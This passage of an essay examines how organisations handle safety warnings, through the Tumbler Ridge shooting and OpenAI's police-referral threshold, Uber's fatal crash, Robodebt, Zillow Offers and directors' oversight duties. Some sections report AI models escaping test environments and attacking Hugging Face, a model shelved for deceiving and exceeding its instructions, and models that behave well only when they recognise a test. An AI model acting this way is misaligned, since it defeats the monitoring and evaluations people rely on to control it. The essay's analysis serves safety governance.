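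A company that updates an AI system every few weeks could drift in the same way. On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the Instant models of November and December 2025 each did worse than the version before. The second drop was less than one percentage point, but by December the failure rate had more than quadrupled since October. Two declines are too few to show that OpenAI's standards had slipped, but they show why a company should compare each update with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version.

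### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenes of gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police.

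OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police. Accounts of the Journal's report differ on who made that decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that the group of employees made it themselves.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, at 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She went on to the local secondary school, where she killed an educational assistant and five children before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

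OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on February 26 that it found the shooter's second account only after her name became public. She added that the company would refer the first account to the police under its current rules. On April 23, Altman apologised to the town in a letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Newton, *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

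The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued OpenAI in March, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). More lawsuits followed in federal court in San Francisco:

- On April 29, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence. They also argued that ChatGPT was a defective product that had failed to challenge the shooter, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).
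- On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints.
- On September 21, British Columbia sued. The province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs and wants the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

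OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In early December, a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

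On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. California psychotherapists can have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI argues that its position is different. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability.

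### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

Both sides agree that OpenAI flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and the company closed it without telling the police. They disagree about what happened between the review and the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' version and the reply of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

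| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers conclude? | Investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. | The company did not identify credible and imminent planning. |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval. | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him. |
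| Why did OpenAI not tell the police? | Leaders put the company's reputation first. | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral. Politics and public relations played no part. |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI failed to act on it. | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting. |

The most serious allegation is that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One September complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. British Columbia also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. But according to Tech Times UK, the province draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting as well as on whistleblowers,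 so its complaint is not fully independent confirmation.

Kwon's denial is specifically about Lehane. He told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, so even by OpenAI's account, the investigators report to an executive whose job covers more than safety. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether any investigator recommended telling the police. Someone could have recommended it and been overruled without Lehane's involvement.

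If staff applied the company's threshold and concluded that the account fell below it, the threshold is the main thing to fix. If they recommended a referral and an executive overruled them, a better threshold might not have helped, because the same executive could have overruled a recommendation based on that one too. Internal messages from June 2025 would probably show which happened.

### The case for a high threshold

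OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company closed the suspect's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The attack may not have been imminent then, so the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported a user who later killed people.

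Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that a high standard for reporting chatbot conversations to the police "sounds quite reasonable", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He compared such reporting to Google monitoring people's emails and reporting on them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that the police often lack the expertise to evaluate such material, including messages from people with mental health problems. OpenAI said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argues that companies should have to disclose their standards so that the public can judge them before a tragedy.

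A rough calculation shows how many harmless people a lower threshold for reporting users to the police might affect. Suppose OpenAI closes 5,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of these users would go on to attack someone. If it reported everyone, it would report 999 harmless people for each attacker. If a careful review instead picked out four of the five attackers and 5% of the others, OpenAI would report about 254 people, or about 62 harmless people for each attacker reported.

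If every report of a real attacker prevented the attack, the policy would be worthwhile as long as an attack was more than 62 times as bad as a mistaken report. If the police could prevent only one in ten of those attacks, an attack would have to be more than about 620 times as bad. Many people would accept 620 mistaken reports to prevent one school shooting. But if the review also caught only one attacker in five, with as many false reports, the figure would rise to about 2,500. A police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can also end badly, and people who fear such a visit may stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone.

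It's uncertain whether a report would have prevented this attack. The police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health contacts, according to The Independent. A warning about guns might have made them look at her case again, or they might have just added it to her file. The drawbridge experiment showed that people who know the outcome tend to judge the earlier decision too harshly.

OpenAI has nevertheless lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. O'Leary wrote that its criteria now allow for the possibility that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat. By April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated more firmly that "we notify law enforcement". These rules are voluntary,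 though, and as of April no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web (2026).

O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", but she didn't say when the new rule took effect. If it was before February 2026, OpenAI could have applied the rule to accounts it had closed under the old one, and might have found Van Rootselaar's. When a company loosens its conditions for acting on a warning, it makes sense to recheck the most serious warnings that narrowly failed the old test.

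### Two emails about monitoring at OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge dispute is partly about whether a recommendation reached top executives. Two OpenAI employees avoided that problem by emailing them directly. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Business Standard.

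The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

The Times saw the messages, so its account of the exchange doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the anonymous employees. Their warning was about weak monitoring rather than an attack on another company, and better monitoring might not have stopped the attack.

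Still, the reply is a clear example of the deaf effect. The employees had asked whether the monitoring was adequate, and the executives answered by citing the release schedule. A deadline can be a good reason to choose a simpler safeguard or accept a small risk, but to decide that, the executives needed an estimate of what the extra monitoring would require and what it might prevent. If a week's delay seemed too long, they could have asked what the employees could do in two days, or limited the tests to models that staff could monitor properly.

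### Uber's self-driving cars

An earlier warning at Uber came days before one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still testing the car, but it counts as a deployed system because it was already driving on public roads.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed senior colleagues about the company's self-driving cars five days before one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He wrote that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that some backup drivers seemed poorly trained, and that the company rarely dismissed them for repeated mistakes. He wanted far fewer cars on the road. Amir Efrati published the email in *The Uber Whistleblower's Email* (2018).

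The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

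Miller's concern about the drivers therefore matched part of what the investigators found. His concern about collisions is harder to assess. The board counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller may also have counted minor damage and human-driven trips. A manager who checked only the official crash records might honestly have concluded that he was exaggerating.

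Five days was also too short to retrain drivers or redesign software. To prevent the crash, Uber would have had to take cars off the road almost at once or go back to putting two people in each car, as it had until late 2017. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and left on the manufacturer's emergency braking, which it had disabled before the crash whenever its own software was driving.

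Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death. The backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### Who held the decision, and on what standard

The people who raised these concerns could not stop the activity themselves. That arrangement can be reasonable, because specialists raise false alarms and someone has to weigh the consequences. But at OpenAI, the executives who heard about the weak monitoring also wanted the models out on time, and at Uber, the managers Miller wrote to were running the programme he criticised, so both groups were judging warnings about their own plans. In the Tumbler Ridge case, only the plaintiffs claim that leaders concerned with the company's image made the decision, and OpenAI denies it.

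The standard of proof also favoured carrying on. Boisjoly told the Challenger commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that the evening before the launch managers wanted them to prove it was unsafe. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was signs of an imminent attack. In the exchange about monitoring, the executives gave no standard, so the employees couldn't know what evidence would have justified a delay. According to the Safety Board, Uber had no formal safety plan for its test programme, and so it had no agreed number of damaged cars at which testing would stop.

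Unlike the other cases, OpenAI had a written threshold for contacting police, so critics could compare it with what happened and the company could change it. The pharmacy chain could also write down a rule, before the next complaint arrives, that staff will block a category of questions whenever the medical adviser puts the chance of a dangerous fault above 10%. The adviser might still be wrong, but an executive who wanted to keep the bot running would have to dispute the estimate or openly break the rule.

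## Board-approved strategies and the authority to halt

A written rule might not be enough to get the pharmacy chain's chatbot blocked if the company's plans depend on the bot. Suppose the board has approved closing half the chain's call centres by December, because it expects the bot to answer most customers' questions, and has told investors how much this will save. Blocking all questions about medicines would still cost $5,000 a day in lost sales, but now it would also overload the remaining call centres and delay the closures.

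Once the board has approved the plan, a project manager who might have asked whether the bot should answer questions about medicines at all asks instead how it can answer enough of them by December. An employee who reports the warfarin fault is also challenging the board, because if the employee is right, the directors approved a plan that won't work as described. Meta's revenue guardrail limited which fixes its staff could propose, and an approved strategy can limit them in the same way even if nobody writes the limit down.

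Organisations need some commitment to their strategies. If every employee could reopen every decision, a company would struggle to sign a lease or train staff. *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (Schwenk, 1985) describes winning commitment as an important concern for executives carrying out a strategy. Commitment becomes a problem when people maintain it after learning that the strategy is wrong.

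### Escalation of commitment

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a course of action after signs that the original decision was a mistake. The classic experiment comes from Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1976. Staw had 240 business students play an executive at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while the others read that a previous executive had chosen. All then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

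Students who had made the first choice themselves and then saw it fail gave the failing division about $13 million on average. The average in each of the other groups was below $10 million. Staw concluded that people spend more to justify their earlier decision.

A database of replications lists two later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed (FORRT, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*). Self-justification is still a plausible explanation for a board's behaviour, but the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in a real boardroom. If Staw was right, the person who approved a plan is a poor choice to decide whether to stop it.

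A board can also misjudge the cost of stopping by counting money it has already spent. Suppose the pharmacy chain has spent $4 million on its bot. Finishing the project will cost another $1 million and save the company $3 million, but will do $2.5 million of harm to customers. Going ahead would leave the company and its customers $500,000 worse off in total. The $4 million is gone either way, but a director who has to explain the loss to shareholders may find it hard to ignore.

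### What progress reports leave out

Even directors with no urge to justify themselves need evidence that could change their minds. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is seriously flawed. Each month it learns whether savings are on target, and they are 90% of the time, whether or not the system is flawed. After a year of good reports, the directors should still think there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, though they will probably feel much more confident in the system.

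They would learn far more from the number of decisions that staff reverse after complaints. If that number is high in 70% of months for a flawed system and 5% for a sound one, a single high month should raise their estimate of the chance that the system is flawed from 10% to about 61%.

A fault can make a system's savings look better. If an automated system bills people for money they don't owe, and some of them pay, the operator's income goes up. The Australian government ran such a system for four years.

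### How Robodebt won approval

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their income. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, and a committee of the Australian Cabinet approved it, not a company board. But outsiders can follow the warnings in unusual detail because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents about the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

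Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures from employers. Robodebt divided these evenly across the period of work, which employers often gave as the whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 she spent on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, she would get a bill for A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

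Officials had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, and human reviewers checked about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years to review at that rate. The promised savings of more than A$1 billion therefore depended on automatic averaging. Averaging also inflated those savings by increasing the debts, by 13% in an internal analysis from December 2014, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

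The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, saw the legal problem early. David Mason, a policy official there, wrote in November 2014 that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how the government would defend such debts in court. A department lawyer was more cautious in December, writing that the debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to SBS, a former director at the department remembered the legal advice as "black and white".

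Social Services planned to drop the proposal but didn't tell Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials later said they had found it laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear. Neither had shown this at meetings with Human Services, whose staff came away thinking Social Services was interested.

On December 23, Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services, and he soon asked for ways to protect the welfare system from fraud and error. Human Services offered him averaging, with estimated savings of A$1.2 billion. Officials at Social Services objected again in January. One of them, Murray Kimber, wrote in a draft email that the proposal was "not supported by current policy or legislation", but a later version was milder, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

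The warning did reach Morrison. In February 2015 he signed a document saying that the scheme would need a change in the law, and he agreed that the departments should work on one. Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it claimed that the government would assess income as before. The Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25.

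The two inquiries disagree about how this happened. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the scheme no longer needed a new law. The Anti-Corruption Commission found more confusion. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled colleagues at Social Services, but accepted that two of the scheme's designers honestly thought averaging was already legal as a last resort. By the time the committee met, Kimber had come to believe that no new law was needed. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, believed assurances that the scheme wouldn't use averaging at all.

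The Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed a rushed timetable and "unreasonable pressure" on staff to deliver the scheme within its early cost predictions. The ministers on the committee were unlikely to catch the error. In the weeks before the budget, they met for four to six hours at a time and mostly read summaries. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio.

### How Robodebt survived five years of legal doubts

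In September 2016, the government went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, without properly evaluating its pilots. Since early that year, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had been warning her supervisor and an internal help desk that averaging would create false debts. She retired in mid-2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded, according to The Canberra Times.

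By January 2017, newspapers were full of wrong debts, and one story described a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have dropped or drastically changed the scheme at this point. But 99,404 people already had debts based on averaging, so stopping would have meant admitting a mistake to all of them. Ministers insisted that nothing had changed in how the government assessed income, while officials collected or avoided legal opinions:

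| Date | Legal advice on averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer, under pressure, called it acceptable as a last resort. | They gave this to the Ombudsman, who was investigating. They handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed, with a false explanation. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft found it impermissible. | They never had the draft finalised. |
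| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for it in one woman's court case. | They recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. | The government stopped relying on it in November. |

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 accepted that the scheme followed the law, and ministers then used it to answer critics. An outside check that depends on the organisation for its information can protect a bad plan. Members of an appeals tribunal had also cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that people owed them. Human Services corrected those cases and carried on with the rest.

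The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts. It had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions to it can't be used in a criminal trial.

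The later inquiry cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. The Royal Commission had thought Morrison might have dishonestly avoided asking an obvious question, but the later inquiry accepted his evidence that he saw no conflict between the February document and the Cabinet proposal, and that he relied on his departments. It stressed that serious mismanagement isn't necessarily corruption. Both inquiries agreed that the proposal was misleading.

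The Anti-Corruption Commission thought that, with competent independent legal advice, the committee would very probably not have approved the scheme without a new law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments attach such advice to any proposal going to Cabinet ministers, and the government has since adopted this rule. The rule would have put Mason's objection, or at least the lawyer's milder version, in front of the people making the decision.

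### Zillow's purchase targets

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to help it buy houses that it then repaired and resold. Investors suing the company allege something closer to the opposite of the common view that the algorithm got prices wrong.

According to investors' allegations, summarised in the court order *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021. It then launched "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%. A 2% increase on a $400,000 house costs $8,000, or $40 million a month at the target of 5,000 homes. The investors claim that Zillow hid the managers' increases from them by crediting improvements to its algorithm.

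Raising the offers could have been reasonable. The algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, so a manager who knew the local market might have been right to pay more. Raising offers in order to buy enough houses to meet the target would be much harder to defend.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the programme, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The courts have so far allowed the investors to sue as a group, without deciding whether their allegations are true. Zillow has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling that lets them do so (Real Estate News, 2026). A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

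Zillow closed its programme within a year of allegedly raising its offers, whereas Robodebt went on for years after its faults became public. One likely reason is that when Zillow overpaid for a house, the loss appeared in its own accounts. Robodebt's errors cost other people money, and they seemed to save the government money until it paid refunds.

### Directors' legal duties

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what their directors must do about warnings. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. Later cases held that directors breach this duty either by failing to set up any such system or by having one and consciously ignoring the problems it reveals.

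Shareholders rarely win these cases. The *Caremark* judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They sue on the company's behalf, so they usually also have to show that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members. Any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

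In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

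A judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and after the first crash it largely accepted the managers' assurances. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

Lawyers call a warning like the first crash a *red flag*. It has to reach the directors and be serious enough that ignoring it suggests bad faith. An engineer's email that her manager never passed on doesn't count as a red flag for the board. Managers who hold back warnings can therefore protect directors from liability, as long as the directors had set up some kind of reporting system.

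In a 2023 McDonald's case, a Delaware judge ruled that officers, the executives who run a company day to day, also have a duty of oversight. They must look for red flags within their own area and report them upwards. The pharmacy chain's chief operating officer would have this duty even if the directors had never heard of the fault. The judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem, though their response hadn't fully worked.

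These claims mostly concern breaches of the law, which is their main limit when applied to AI companies. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge cyberattack, partly because shareholders hadn't alleged that the company broke any law. A board that approves a flattering but legal chatbot would probably be similarly protected. Directors who knowingly approve an illegal plan are much more exposed, even if they expect the profits to exceed the fines.

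### Two companies that stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back. With this decision, OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise to treat deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

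Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't show that she could have made it alone. In 2024, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the power to delay launches. Employees have good reason to bring their concerns to Jain's team if it can stop a launch even when Altman disagrees. If Altman has to agree, they may wonder whether the decision would have been the same if OpenAI had badly needed a new product that month.

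September wasn't such a month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models. By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did give up what it had expected to be a major improvement in working without human help. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited only a month or two longer than planned.

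Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company will not put new frontier models on general release until it has better filters against misuse. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

Anthropic could lose sales if competitors launch better models during the pause on releases, but it can keep selling the models it already has. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Six weeks may still be long enough to fix specific security problems.

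Amodei is also responsible for Anthropic's growth, so the announcement shows that a chief executive can pause the company's strategy, but not that a safety team could do so against the chief executive's wishes.

Both companies held back models that customers weren't yet using. Withdrawing a product that people already depend on is harder, especially if the company has got rid of the system it replaced. The pharmacy chain could prepare for this when it approves its plan. Suppose that keeping 20 call-centre workers for an extra six months costs $600,000. If there is a 15% chance that the chain will have to withdraw the bot, and doing so without those workers would cost $6 million, the expected saving from keeping them is $900,000. The chief operating officer would also find it much easier to act on a warning if there were still staff to answer the phones.

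### The dispute between researchers and management

The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises an Axios report of November 24 based on more than 20 interviews. Researchers at both companies feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the race with competitors first. Some thought the companies should pause training.

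The interviews took place before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show what the interviewees thought of it. They also weren't a representative survey, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to journalists. Other experts were convinced that people could keep control of much more capable systems. Executives at both companies point to medical and scientific benefits, and warn that China could overtake the United States if American companies stopped.

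David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety staff after three and a half years, wrote in *The Atlantic* in October that the company's culture was "broken". He described repeated failures of safety controls across the industry and wanted standards like those for nuclear power plants, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

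The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has raised the more technical problem that models are getting better at telling when someone is watching them. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, tests catch 80% of dangerous models, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, the tests catch only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance rises to about 6%.

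OpenAI was sensible to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed a test, and the failure shows that the company's tests can still catch some problems. But Selsam's concern applies to any model that passes, including the version OpenAI released in November. To address that concern, a company would also need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of what its models do in ordinary work, and someone with the authority to halt a model that had already passed.

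## What written records do, and why people avoid making them

OpenAI and its employees disagree about how clearly testers warned that version HH of GPT-4o flattered users. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI and the victims' families disagree about whether an executive overruled the staff who reviewed the shooter's account. A short note written at the time, recording what the staff recommended and who made the decision, could have settled either dispute.

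A *risk acceptance record* is a dated document that states a risk, the options, the decision and who made it. Once it exists, the people involved can't easily change their account of the decision.

### What a record changes

A record shows who knew about a risk, and when. When US states sued Meta, the company argued that some employees' belief that its apps were addictive didn't prove that executives knew their public denials were false. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence of the executives' own knowledge to justify a trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The evidence included a 2019 email with statistics on "problematic use" that Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both received.

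A record also makes a particular person say yes or no. When a warning sits in a chat channel that twelve people read, each can assume someone else is dealing with it. An executive who has to sign her name has a reason to read the evidence first. If she refuses to sign, the team knows it doesn't have permission to go ahead.

When employees leave, the company can lose their knowledge of why a decision was made. If a fifth of a company's employees leave each year, there is about a one-in-four chance that two people who know why a safeguard exists will both have left within three years. Their successors may then remove the safeguard as a pointless burden.

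Courts, regulators and auditors can also compare a record with what happened later. This can hurt managers, but it can also help them, because a manager who took a sensible risk needs evidence of how small it looked at the time. The protection is limited, though, because hindsight still affected students in the drawbridge experiment even though they knew what the city's memorandum said.

### A record for the pharmacy chatbot

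For the warfarin fault, the pharmacy chain's chief operating officer might sign a one-page record like this:

| Risk acceptance record | March 12 |
|---|---|
| Finding | After the latest update, the chatbot told a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe. The combination can cause serious bleeding. |
| Evidence | One transcript, attached. Three attempts to reproduce the answer failed. The medical adviser sees a 20% chance that the error is more than a one-off. |
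| People affected | Unknown. The bot has 200,000 conversations about medicines a day. An error in 1 of every 10,000 would affect 20 people a day. |
| Options | (1) Change nothing. (2) Block questions that mention blood thinners, losing $200 a day in sales. (3) Block all questions about medicines, losing $5,000 a day. |
| Decision | Option 2, while staff run 30,000 test conversations. |
| Risk accepted | The bot may still give dangerous advice about other medicines, or to customers who don't mention their blood thinner. |
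| Owner | Helen Marsh, chief operating officer |
| Review date | March 19. The block stays until Marsh signs a new record. |
| Dissent | The medical adviser prefers option 3 until staff have tested other common drug combinations. |

The attached transcript lets Marsh read the dangerous answer itself instead of the team leader's mild summary. The record also shows how weak the evidence is. If a customer suffers a bleed on March 15, investigators can judge Marsh on a single transcript and a 20% estimate instead of on what everyone learned afterwards.

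Without the review date, a decision meant for one week could become permanent because nobody looks at it again. If Marsh is on holiday on March 19, the block stays in place, so a delay costs the company $200 a day but doesn't expose customers to the fault.

Writing the plan down also lets a colleague find mistakes in it, and this plan has one. If 30,000 ordinary test conversations produce no dangerous answers, staff can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But a rate just under that would still affect almost 20 people and do nearly $2,000 of harm a day, ten times the cost of the block. Lifting the block makes sense only if the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and staff would need about 300,000 clean conversations to show that. They would need far fewer if they tested only questions about blood thinners.

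### When it is cheaper not to know

Written records can protect careful managers, but they can also prove that careless ones knew about a danger. This gives companies a reason not to make records, and sometimes not to do the research that would go into them.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has a fault that will do $40 million of harm to users. A study costing almost nothing would show whether the fault exists, and repairing it would cost $15 million. If the company never looks, victims will struggle to prove that it was careless and will win only $10 million. If it finds the fault and leaves it unrepaired, its own report will help them win $50 million.

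| Choice | Cost if the fault exists | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the chatbot | $10 million | $2 million |
| Study it and repair any fault | $15 million | $3 million |
| Study it and carry on regardless | $50 million | $10 million |

The $50 million penalty rightly discourages the company from finding the fault and ignoring it. But the company's cheapest choice is not to look, even though a repair would cost much less than the harm. If courts made companies pay $20 million for a fault they should have looked for, not looking would cost $4 million on average, and running the study and repairing any fault it found would cost the company less.

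American law partly does this. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people who believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it can count as knowing it. This rule is much harder to use against a company that simply never gets round to funding a study.

Employees have their own reasons to avoid putting concerns in writing. Someone who types "this could kill a customer" may have to explain the sentence to a hostile lawyer years later, so a manager may suggest talking about it in person. Officials can also leave a document as an unfinished draft, as Australian officials did with a law firm's advice on Robodebt.

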